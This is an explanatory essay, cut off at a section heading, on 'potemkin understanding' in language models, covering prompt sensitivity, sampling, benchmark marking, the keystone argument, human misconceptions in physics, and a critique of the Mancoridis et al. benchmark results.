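# Potemkin understanding in language models, and how the wording of a prompt changes their answers

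## How language models answer questions and how their answers are tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often define a concept as well as an expert and then misapply it. They can also answer a question correctly, then answer it differently when someone rewords it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) coined the term "potemkin understanding" for correct test answers that would show understanding in a person but do not show it in a model.

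Their opening example uses GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. A prompt is the text that a user gives to a language model, and the model's output is a reply to it. The first prompt asked what an ABAB rhyming scheme is, and GPT-4o replied correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The next prompt gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing and asked it to fill the gap so that the poem followed the ABAB scheme. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o supplied "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered "No". "Soft" suits the winter scene and has the vowel of "frost" and "lost", which end the other two lines, so the choice was not random. But "about" would also have suited the scene, and it rhymes with "out".

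The term "Potemkin understanding" comes from Potemkin villages, the sham settlements that Grigory Potemkin, a minister and favourite of Catherine the Great, supposedly put up along the Dnieper to impress her and her foreign guests on her journey to Crimea in 1787. Historians regard the story as largely a myth, but people still use the phrase for any façade with little behind it. Although Potemkin meant to deceive in the story, Mancoridis and colleagues define their term by a model's right and wrong answers and attribute no intention to the model.

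A single exchange of this kind is weak evidence, because GPT-4o might have written "about" if the researchers had sent the same prompt again. Its answer can vary because of how a language model produces text.

### Next-word probabilities and sampling

A language model takes in a stretch of text and estimates how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Leiden", which one method splits into "Lei" and "den". For most purposes, tokens can be thought of as words. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the word that actually came next. Later rounds of training adapt it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

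The probability of a whole answer is a product of such steps. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *n* words, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the exact text of *x*. Two prompts that mean the same thing are still different strings, so the formula need not give the same probabilities for both. Training may bring the two sets of probabilities close together, but only experiments can show how close. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the choice of certain words in a prompt, or even their order, can influence the answer. Prompt sensitivity usually refers to a change in a model's answers or score when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning.

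To turn probabilities into text, a program picks one word, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The program can pick the most probable word every time, but more often it samples, drawing a word at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model gave "soft" a probability of 0.6, "about" 0.3 and "proud" 0.1 for the gap in the poem (the numbers are invented). With the same model and prompt, sampling would then produce the correct rhyme, "about", in roughly three runs out of ten.

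A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable word. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With *T* = 0.5, the invented figures become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of "soft" approaches 1. A low temperature therefore makes repeated answers more consistent, but it does not make them correct. Even at zero, commercial services sometimes return different answers to identical prompts, because small rounding differences in the arithmetic can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

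A model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot can refer to earlier remarks only because the software around it copies the conversation into each new prompt. When researchers show a model its own poem in a fresh prompt and ask whether the poem rhymes, the model has no record of having written it. A prompt may also include a few questions with their answers before the question being tested, which researchers call a few-shot prompt. These examples do not change the model's parameters, but they are part of the text on which the probabilities depend, so choosing different examples can also change the answer.

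### What a reasoning model adds

In one school problem, four trays hold two dozen cookies each, and 16 people share them equally. To answer correctly at once, a model must give a high probability to "6" as the next word. If it first writes that 4 × 24 = 96, only 96 / 16 remains, because the next prediction depends on the text so far, which now includes that result. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in 2022, accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 such problems, rose from 16% to 47% when researchers added worked steps to the examples in a prompt. Other researchers then found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone also helped considerably.

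In a method called self-consistency, a program samples several chains of thought for one problem and takes the most common final answer, which typically raises accuracy by another 10 to 20 percentage points. This works because many different chains lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. The gain also means that single runs of the same prompt often gave different answers.

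A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Developers usually train it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model produces several attempts, an automatic checker rewards those that reach the correct result, and the training makes similar attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had to choose the missing word of the poem in one step. A model that first lists candidates can check whether each rhymes with "out" and discard "soft" before it answers. However, a mistake in an early step can carry through to the final answer.

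### Benchmarks and the two ways of marking

Researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. One of the best-known benchmarks is MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on general and professional knowledge. A high score is evidence that a model can answer similar questions. It is weaker evidence that the model has the ability the benchmark is named after, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. Another problem is contamination. If the questions and answers were in the training text, a model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

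Because sampling makes answers vary, a score also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Pass@K counts a problem as solved if any of *K* attempts is correct. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt would score 30% under Pass@1 and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, under Pass@5.

An evaluator can mark an answer in two ways. One is to compare the probabilities of the label words, without generating any text. The evaluator puts the question and its options into the prompt, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next word. The label with the highest probability counts as the answer. If B receives 0.20 and the other three labels receive 0.20 in total, the evaluator records B, even though the model assigns the remaining 0.60 to words that would begin some other reply, such as "The"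 or "Both". The method takes little compute, involves no random draw, and works on models that have not been trained for conversation. But it measures probabilities that chatbot users do not see, it does not let the model write a chain of thought before answering, and companies that sell access to their models often do not release the probabilities it needs.

The alternative is to let the model write its reply and then read the text. This can be done by a person, a program that searches for a letter or phrase, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that marks another model's answers by meaning rather than exact wording. Mancoridis and colleagues used several of these methods. When a model had to say whether an example fitted a concept, they used a program to compare its reply with the correct label, and excluded replies that were not in the required format. They judged the models' literary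 examples themselves.

Marking the text a model writes comes closer to what users experience, but a crude marking program can make mistakes. A model asked whether a whale is a fish, with "B" standing for "no", may reply that whales are mammals. That is correct, but a program that searches only for the letter B will mark it wrong. If a reworded prompt leads the model to phrase the same answer differently, its score can fall even though its answer has not changed. Anyone who reports a drop in score after rewording therefore needs to establish whether the model or the marking caused it.

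### Four different failures

Reports of unreliable language models often run together four things that call for different tests.

| Failure | Example | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | A model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. | One prompt and the correct answer |
| Different answers to the same prompt | "What is the capital of Australia?" yields Canberra on one run and Sydney on the next. | Repeated runs of one prompt |
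| Different answers to equivalent questions | "What is the capital of Australia?" yields Canberra, and "Which city is Australia's capital?" yields Sydney. | Two or more wordings, and agreement that they are equivalent |
| A correct explanation with failed use | A model explains the ABAB scheme and then offers "soft" as a rhyme for "out". | Two tasks on one concept, each with its own marking |

A model can be consistent without being correct, for example by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, however the question is worded. A model's accuracy on a benchmark can also stay exactly the same after the questions are reworded, even though many individual answers change, if equal numbers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

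Questions are equivalent when they differ in wording but have the same correct answer for the same reason. "What is two plus two?" and "How many legs does a dog have?" are not equivalent, because their answers match only by coincidence. Researchers can also keep the wording and reorder the options of a multiple-choice question, as in a study of 11 models that Science News describes.

Researchers can easily mistake random variation for an effect of wording. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.8 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2, however the question is worded. If a researcher tries two wordings once each, the answers will still differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. To show that the wording matters, the researcher has to run each version many times, or remove the random draw, and find a larger difference than repeating a single prompt produces.

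A correct explanation followed by failed use is harder to interpret, because explaining and using are different tasks and people do not always manage both. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem and then makes errors when carrying out the steps. They add that a person who can describe long division may also make a mistake when dividing 12,345 by 42. A mismatch between explanation and use therefore does not by itself distinguish a model from a person. The rhyme example is stranger because the task was so small and because of the final "No". A person who can tell that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme can check this before writing the word down. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would give this combination of answers.

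The claim that language models have Potemkin understanding is about patterns of error. Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of predictable ways, which well-chosen questions can rule out. If models go wrong in other ways, passing the exam rules out much less. This differs from the claim that language models lack grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about, for example through perception or action. A model could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it even if it had a camera and a robot arm, and one with access only to text might make only the mistakes that people make.

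## Why passing a human exam may not show understanding in a model

Many people conclude that a language model understands game theory if it passes an exam in the subject, because a person who passed would. Researchers expect a program that sorts X-ray images correctly to do well on similar X-rays, but nobody credits it with an understanding of vision. Mancoridis and colleagues built a formal argument about when passing an exam shows that a model understands the subject.

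### Interpretations and keystones

In this argument, a concept is a set of rules for classifying things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haiku from other poems. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact, not a concept, because it gives no rule to apply to new cases.

For a given concept, let *X* be the set of all relevant strings, meaning pieces of text such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is any function

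*f*: *X* → {0, 1}

that assigns 1 to a string if it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 if it does not. Exactly one interpretation, *f*∗, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains the interpretations that people might hold, so every member of it except *f*∗ is a possible human misunderstanding. The set *F*ₗ contains the interpretations that any possible language model might have.

No examiner can check a person's answers on every string in *X*. An exam is practical only if a few questions can rule out all the misunderstandings that people have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, it is a minimal set *S* ⊆ *X* such that

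if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*∗(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*∗.

"Minimal" means that the set stops working if the examiner drops any question from it.

For example, suppose people interpret the school rule for haiku, three lines of five, seven and five syllables, in only three ways. Some have the rule right, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three lines will do. The examiner can ask whether a definition is correct (question A) and whether each of three poems is a haiku (B, C and D). In this table, bold marks a wrong answer.

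| Interpretation | A: the 5-7-5 definition | B: a 5-7-5 poem | C: a 5-8-5 poem | D: a 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-8-5 syllables | **0** | **0** | **1** | 0 |
| Any three lines | **0** | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| A model | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |

Of the three human interpretations, only the correct one gives the right answer to A, so A is a keystone by itself. C is also a keystone by itself. B and D form another keystone together, because B exposes only the person who believes in 5-8-5 and D exposes only the person who accepts any three lines.

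The model in the last row accepts the correct definition but then accepts a 5-8-5 poem. No person in the table answers that way. Under Definition 2.1 of the paper, a model has potemkin understanding if *f*(*x*) = *f*∗(*x*) for all *x* in a keystone but *f* ≠ *f*∗. Every string on which they differ is then a potemkin. Here the keystone is A and the potemkin is C.

Four yes-or-no questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of answers. Eight of these include a correct answer to question A, but seven of those eight also include a mistake on at least one other question. Question A tests people's understanding only because people never give any of those seven patterns.

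### When a human exam works for a model

Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test of models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. To prove this, suppose a model with interpretation *f* answers every question in a keystone correctly. Since *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, a person might also hold *f*, so *f* = *f*∗ by the definition of a keystone.

The proof uses the equality only to get from *F*ₗ to *F*ₕ, so it is enough that *F*ₗ ⊆ *F*ₕ. Models need not make every mistake that people make, as long as they make no others. If no model ever treated haiku as having a 5-8-5 pattern, the human keystones would still work, though D would then be enough without B.

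Even this condition is stricter than necessary. A model that got all four questions wrong would have an interpretation that no person holds, but it would also fail every keystone, so it would mislead nobody. An exam *S* works for models as long as no wrong interpretation in *F*ₗ gives the right answers on all of *S*. The paper's abstract presents human-like misunderstanding as a requirement for valid tests, but the proof shows only that it would be sufficient.

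One potemkin is enough to show that a keystone is not a valid test of models in general, because it means a model passed without the correct interpretation. But *F*ₗ covers every possible language model, including very weak ones, so a single bad model can disprove the test's general validity. That result is much weaker evidence about whether the exam is informative for another model. To find that out, researchers have to look at that model's own errors.

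A high score is still evidence that a model can answer similar questions. But people usually want a model for other tasks that use the same concepts, and to infer from the score that it can do those tasks, they have to assume it has no potemkins.

### Are human misunderstandings few and structured?

If people showed all 16 patterns, the only keystone would be all four questions together. For a real concept, the keystone would be the whole of *X*, and no exam would work for anyone. The argument therefore works only if human misunderstandings follow some structure.

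Some of the best evidence that people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways comes from physics teaching. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test in everyday language, and its wrong options come from beliefs that students actually hold. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992), the article that introduced the test, lists 28 misconceptions in six groups. One is that greater mass implies greater force. Students who think of a collision as a struggle expect the stronger side to win, so they say that a heavy truck pushes a light car harder than the car pushes the truck. By Newton's third law, the two forces are equal. Someone with this belief will make the same mistake about many different collisions, so a teacher can predict it.

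A short keystone can rule out a very large number of human misunderstandings. For example, a person could hold any combination of 28 misconceptions, which makes 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations. If for each misconception there is one question that everybody who holds it gets wrong, then 28 questions are enough, because anyone who answers them all correctly holds none of the misconceptions.

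A person who holds a misconception may not show it every time. Researchers disagree about how coherent students' ideas of force are. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) argue that children begin with a relatively coherent theory of the everyday physical world. Others think a student's knowledge is a loose collection of pieces, and that different problems bring out different pieces. DiSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, challenged earlier evidence for coherence and concluded that neither term had a clear definition.

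The results also depend on who is studied and where. Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, note that an international series of studies varied substantially in how consistently students explained force. Their own study found differences between school grades and between academic majors, but not between two Turkish cities.

Even Vosniadou and Skopeliti expect some fragmentation when people learning science try to fit what they are taught into beliefs that contradict it. Students who sit science exams are in this position. If a student thinks that the heavier object pushes harder in collisions but not when two people push against each other, one question about Newton's third law may miss the misconception, so the examiner has to ask about several situations.

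### People who can state a definition but not use it

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone for each concept. They have faith that people who can clearly define a haiku understand haiku. This assumption may be reasonable for haiku but is a poor one for physics.

*Who needs Physics Education Research!?* (Hestenes, 1998) describes a typical university course. Nearly 80% of the students could state Newton's third law at the beginning, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end, according to the Force Concept Inventory. The gap was probably no smaller at the beginning, before the course had been taught.

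The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur read about such results and at first assumed they did not apply at Harvard. *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (Mazur, 2007) describes what happened when Mazur gave the class a test of this kind. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught "or by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on it than on a midterm exam that Mazur had considered far more difficult.

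Mazur then put two problems about electric circuits into a 1991 exam. In one, students had to set up and solve equations. In the other, they only had to reason about what happens when a switch closes. About 52% of the students scored roughly the same on both, 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual problem, and 9% did worse on the calculation. Some students got full marks for the calculation and zero for the conceptual problem. Students can evidently memorise both definitions and methods of calculation, so a test that asks for a definition and a standard calculation is not always a keystone.

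The problem extends beyond beginners. The physicist Lillian McDermott found that people who believed a circuit uses up current could often state that "current is conserved". Only about 15% each of high-school physics teachers and university scientists outside physics correctly answered the same question about the brightness of bulbs. Hestenes and his co-authors interviewed 16 graduate students about why things float and judged that only two really understood it. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from differences in pressure.

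Such failures also occur when students have the definition in front of them. Asghari's *Surprises from mathematics education research* reviews a 2004 study in which Edwards and Ward interviewed eight students on a university algebra course. The students had to decide whether various objects satisfied written definitions, which they could consult throughout. Ward had bet that students would rely on the definition when a technical term had no everyday meaning to distract them, but lost. The students replaced an unfamiliar kind of multiplication with operations they already knew, such as multiplying out brackets.

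Psychologists use the term "inert knowledge" for knowledge that a person seems to have but does not use. It is named after the "inert ideas" in education that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained about in 1929. In *Träges Wissen*, a German review of the research, Renkl (1996) found three kinds of explanation. People may have the necessary knowledge but fail to call on it at the right moment. They may have learned it in a form they cannot apply. Or knowledge may always be tied to the situation in which people learned it, in which case psychologists were wrong to expect it to transfer. On any of these accounts, a correct definition is weak evidence that someone can use the concept.

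A student could memorise the 5-7-5 rule for an exam but never count syllables, and accept any three-line poem as a haiku. If even one such student existed, stating the rule correctly would not be enough to show that a person understands haiku.

| Who answers | A: definition | B: 5-7-5 poem | C: 5-8-5 poem | D: 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | right | right | right | right |
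| 5-8-5 syllables | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Any three lines | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Memorised the rule, accepts any three lines | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| A model | right | right | wrong | right |

The student answers A correctly without understanding haiku, so A is no longer a keystone. The student also gets C wrong, as the model does, so answering A correctly and then missing C no longer distinguishes the model from people.

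### Richer keystones

The best reply is that the student who crammed only shows that A was a bad choice of keystone. Questions B and D together are still a keystone, because the student gets D wrong. The model answers both correctly but still gets C wrong, so that pair works as a test of understanding for every person in the table, including the student, but not for the model.

Question C would have revealed this model's misunderstanding. But another model might get only B wrong and so pass a test consisting only of C. An examiner who knows only how people misunderstand a concept cannot tell which of the human keystones will also reveal misunderstanding in models.

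Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a real keystone may need more than a definition. In their example, we might not say that a student who can state the quadratic formula understands it until they have applied it a few times. They also repeated part of their analysis with application questions added to the keystone.

In practice, the Force Concept Inventory is close to a richer keystone. Hestenes and colleagues warn against giving much weight to single questions, because students sometimes answer correctly without Newtonian ideas or slip despite having them. In their view, only someone who thinks in Newtonian terms will choose Newtonian answers consistently across the whole test. They set the threshold at 80%. This is looser than the formal definition, which requires every answer in *S* to be right, but it allows for slips.

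The reply preserves the argument's logic, but it makes any particular experiment harder to interpret. A researcher who uses a definition as a keystone needs evidence that people who can give the definition can also use the concept. For the physics concepts above, the evidence suggests otherwise. For simple concepts such as rhyme, most readers will probably share the confidence of Mancoridis and colleagues, but the assumption still needs to be tested.

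### Does a model have a single interpretation?

Definition 2.1 treats a model as having only one interpretation. A function gives exactly one value for each string, but a model that samples its words may accept a poem on one run and reject it on the next. To get a single value, a researcher could ask many times and take the most common answer as *f*(*x*).

A model receives a poem inside a prompt, and it may answer "Is this a haiku?" differently from "Does this poem follow the rules of haiku?" The researcher would then need a separate interpretation *f*ᵥ for each wording *v*. A model could have the correct interpretation when a question looks like an exam and a wrong one when a user asks in passing.

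A model's answer can also depend on how it is asked. GPT-4o used "soft" to rhyme with "out" in a poem, but answered "No" when asked directly whether the two words rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues do not prescribe a single way of turning a model's output into a 0 or a 1, so their definition does not determine which of these answers belongs to *f*. They do recognise that a model might have either a consistent but slightly wrong idea of a concept or several conflicting ideas, and they devised an incoherence score to distinguish the two.

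If a model's ideas conflict, no single row of the table describes it. The warning about exams still applies, perhaps more strongly. Correct answers to one set of prompts would be evidence only about prompts of that kind, because the model would have no stable interpretation to apply to other tasks.

The definition also counts any mistake as a failure to understand. Suppose a model answers each question about haiku correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After passing a one-question keystone, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of making at least one mistake in the next ten questions. If it makes one, it has potemkin understanding by the strict definition, but so would a careful person who slipped one time in ten. The rate of mistakes after a correct keystone answer is therefore more informative than whether any occur, and Mancoridis and colleagues report such rates.

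People do not always have a single interpretation either. *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics* (Tall and Vinner, 1981) describes a questionnaire for 36 students who were starting mathematics at an English university. Fourteen said that the sum 1 + 9/10 + 9/100 + … approaches a limit of 2, but that 0.999… is less than 1. The first answer implies that 0.999… equals 1. When a later test asked the students to write decimals as fractions, 13 of the 14 wrote that 0.999… was equal to 1. One student wrote "rubbish" at the end of a line of steps that started from 0.333… = 1/3.

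Tall and Vinner distinguish the definition of a concept that a person can state from their "concept image", everything they associate with the concept. Different questions bring up different parts of this image, and the person may notice a contradiction between two parts only when both come up together. The set *F*ₕ, in which each person has one fixed interpretation, is therefore a simplification. A fair comparison between people and models has to give both the same changes of wording and measure how much the answers of each vary.

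### The older idea of construct validity

Psychologists used the term "construct validity" long before language models existed. It refers to the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, and Mancoridis and colleagues place their own work under this heading.

A dispute over one question in the Force Concept Inventory shows how researchers establish whether a question measures understanding. The physicist David Griffiths argued that question 19, on how forces combine, was ambiguous. He gave a sound physical argument for each option, so good students might choose a "wrong" one. Hestenes replied that interviews had found nobody who understood the concepts but missed the question. He said the interviews had instead shown that too many students chose the right answer for the wrong reasons. A later revision of the test dropped the question, and average scores fell slightly.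 Other researchers continued to examine the test as a whole. For example, Huffman and Heller (1995) analysed students' results in *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?*

Validity in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on evidence about the people who take the test, whereas a keystone either works or does not. The formal argument gives no procedure for finding a keystone. It does show precisely why a test that is valid for one group may fail for another, because the second group may misinterpret a concept in ways that nobody in the first group does.

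The Winograd Schema Challenge, for example, was meant to require common sense. A program had to work out what a pronoun referred to in pairs of sentences that differed by one word. In a sentence about a fallen tree and a roof, the pronoun meant the tree if the word was "removed" and the roof if it was "repaired". But training text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, as Science News explains, so a language model could choose correctly from word associations alone. A person would normally picture the fallen tree, and the designers had no reason to guard against a test-taker who knew only which words tend to occur together.

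Interviews with physics students therefore cannot validate the Force Concept Inventory for language models. Researchers would have to collect the models' own mistakes, look for patterns in them, and write questions that expose those patterns. They would also have to recheck the questions on each new model, since its mistakes might differ.

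## Defining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis and colleagues built a benchmark of 32 concepts. They asked seven models to define each concept and then use it, and counted how often a model made mistakes after giving a correct definition.

### The concepts and the tasks

Twelve of the concepts are literary techniques, such as haiku and accismus, which means pretending to refuse something one wants. Nine come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The other eleven are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing something only because of what one has already put into it.

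The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among them. Each model defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves. A correct definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for instance, had to give the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG and state that the whole poem is in iambic pentameter.

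The definition served as the keystone. The models then had to use each concept in three ways:

- In classification, the model saw an example and had to decide whether it was a true instance of the concept.
- In generation, it had to write a new example that met extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield".
- In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one. It might have to fill a gap in a haiku, for example.

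The source of the correct answers varied from field to field.

| Field | Examples for classification | Who marked the models' own examples and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | Ten per concept, from the researchers and from recent poetry competitions | The researchers |
| Game theory | Ten per concept, from economics PhD students | A computer program |
| Psychological biases | 40 Reddit posts, with two biases to look for in each | Psychologists |

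The competition poems were newer than the models' training text, so no model could have memorised them. The Reddit posts came from r/AmIOverreacting, a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting to a situation. Mancoridis and colleagues hired behavioural scientists through Upwork, a freelancing website, to judge whether each post's writer showed a given bias. Three of them judged each pairing of post and bias, and the majority view counted as the correct answer.

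Mancoridis and colleagues say their dataset has 3,159 labelled data points, but the parts they list (224 definitions, 2,030 classifications, 224 generated examples and 791 edits) add up to 3,269. They do not explain the difference of about 3%.

### How often the models went wrong

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time (211 of 224 definitions). After a correct definition, the potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing.

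These three numbers are on different scales. For generation and editing, the potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that share so that a rate of 1 means no better than guessing. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27.5% of the answers wrong. This table gives the rates for each model and converts the classification rates back to percentages of wrong answers.

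| Model | Classification: potemkin rate | Classification: wrong | Generation: wrong | Editing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
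| All seven | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

One table in the conference version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44. This must be a misprint, because every model's rate is higher and another table in the same version gives 0.55.

Critics say the doubling inflates the numbers. It accounts for guessing, since a 27.5% error rate is much worse on a yes-or-no question than on a task where guessing almost never works. But it also makes classification look like the models' weakest task, even though they gave the fewest wrong answers on it.

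The models failed at generation and editing about 40% of the time. One critic put these error rates at about 20% by halving all three columns of the original table to undo the doubling, but the note under the table mentions doubling only for classification. GPT-4o's results confirm that the other two columns were not doubled. It wrote one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and its potemkin rate there was 0.78, or seven wrong out of nine. Halving that rate would give three and a half wrong examples, which is impossible. Likewise, its rate of 0.25 on twelve literary edits means three wrong answers, and halving it would give one and a half.

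The overall rates also hide large differences between fields. These are simple averages of the seven models' error rates, again with classification converted back:

| Field | Classification: wrong | Generation: wrong | Editing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising game theory concepts and worst at producing examples of them. The reverse was true of psychological biases. A model's success with a concept evidently depended heavily on the task, so its grasp of the concept is hard to sum up in one number. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which accounts for 630 of the 791 edits.

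### Some of the mistakes

In an appendix, Mancoridis and colleagues present mistakes they selected because people would not typically make them. One model correctly defined a slant rhyme as a pair of words that sound similar without fully rhyming, but when asked for an example, it offered "glow" and "leather", whose endings do not sound similar.

Other examples are less convincing. A model correctly explained that an anapest is a group of three syllables with the stress on the last. When asked to complete "Further ___" to make one, it added "than before", which is wrong because it gives five syllables. But the question was faulty, since "further" normally has its stress on the first syllable and no ending could have produced an anapest.

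Another question was about the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice us. The model had to supply a line that would make a post show the bias. It suggested that the writer might feel "like all eyes are on me" while knowing that this was probably untrue. Mancoridis and colleagues count this as a mistake, presumably because a person who knows the truth is not overestimating anything. A reader could reasonably object that the term describes the feeling.

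### Extra conditions in the generation task

A model could also fail the generation task without misusing the concept. For literary techniques, each prompt combined a theme, a rule about form and a required word. A model might have to write a paradox about gratitude that avoids all adjectives and includes the word "gravity". A valid paradox with one adjective would break the instructions without showing that the model misunderstood paradox.

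In game theory, the conditions could turn a question about a concept into a small math problem. In one prompt, the task is to construct a game with a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium in which the first player chooses action A with probability 0.3 and action B with probability 0.7. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players choose at random, the second player's two actions must have the same average payoff, because otherwise that player would always choose the better one. If the second player's first action has a payoff of 7 against A and 0 against B, its average is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.1. The other action must also average 2.1, for example with a payoff of 0 against A and 3 against B.

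A student who can define this equilibrium may not realise that the first player's probabilities depend on the second player's payoffs, or may make an arithmetic mistake. The 71% error rate for generating game theory examples is therefore weak evidence that the models misunderstood the concepts in a way humans would not, and better evidence that most of these models could not solve such problems reliably. Classification tests understanding more directly, because the model only has to apply the concept to a given example.

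### Keystones with more than a definition

Because people can memorise a definition without understanding it, Mancoridis and colleagues added up to four classification questions to the keystone. They looked only at concepts for which a model had answered the whole keystone correctly, and counted the model as understanding a concept if it also answered ten further classification questions correctly. They left out models that did no better than guessing.

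The average score for understanding was 0.19 when the keystone contained only a definition, and 0.40 when it also included four classification questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call the improvement modest, and 0.40 does look low for a model that has already given five correct answers about a concept.

But the score is very strict. The models classified about 72% of the examples correctly, so a score as low as 0.19 makes sense only if a model had to get all ten further questions right. If each answer is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance of getting all ten right is *p*¹⁰. Even someone who answers 95% of questions correctly would fail to show "understanding" about 40% of the time.

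The same formula can turn the scores back into accuracies, but only approximately, because a model's accuracy varies from concept to concept. A score of 0.19 corresponds to about 85% correct on each question, and 0.40 to about 91%. A model that passed the largest keystone would therefore probably classify about ten out of eleven further examples correctly.

The score doubled from 0.19, which suggests that the models were reliable on some concepts and unreliable on others, and that a few application questions helped to tell these apart. If a model had the same accuracy on every concept, correct answers in the keystone would not help to predict the next ten, and the score would have stayed at 0.19. The larger keystone is therefore the better test, although passing it does not guarantee understanding.

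Mancoridis and colleagues also do not explain what the ten further questions were. The benchmark has only ten classification examples for each literary or game theory concept, so using four in the keystone would leave no more than six. They call the test a simulation, which must have reused examples or calculated the likely results from the models' accuracy, and neither method is equivalent to asking ten new questions.

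### How people would have scored

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their questions to people. They considered the objection that people might also fail the tasks, and answered it by pointing to mistakes like "glow" and "leather". Those examples show that some of the errors are strange, but not how many. If people who could define the concepts misclassified 20% of the examples, most of the 27.5% that the models misclassified might be mistakes that people commonly make, but very little of it would be if people misclassified only 2%.

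This is the most serious gap in the study, because the claim about potemkins is a comparison with people. People are likely to make some of these errors too, since many physics students who can state Newton's third law fail to apply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports experiments in which people and language models completed short descriptions of ordinary situations. Changing one word could make both groups more or less accurate, and people who did well on one problem did not necessarily do well on another that seemed to need the same knowledge.

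Mancoridis and colleagues could have compared the models with people without much difficulty by asking volunteers to define the concepts and then answer some of the 290 classification questions each model answered. For the psychological biases, they already had part of the data, because three experts judged each question. The share of individual judgements that went against the majority would have given a rough human error rate, but the researchers do not report it.

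### Judging strangers' biases from Reddit posts

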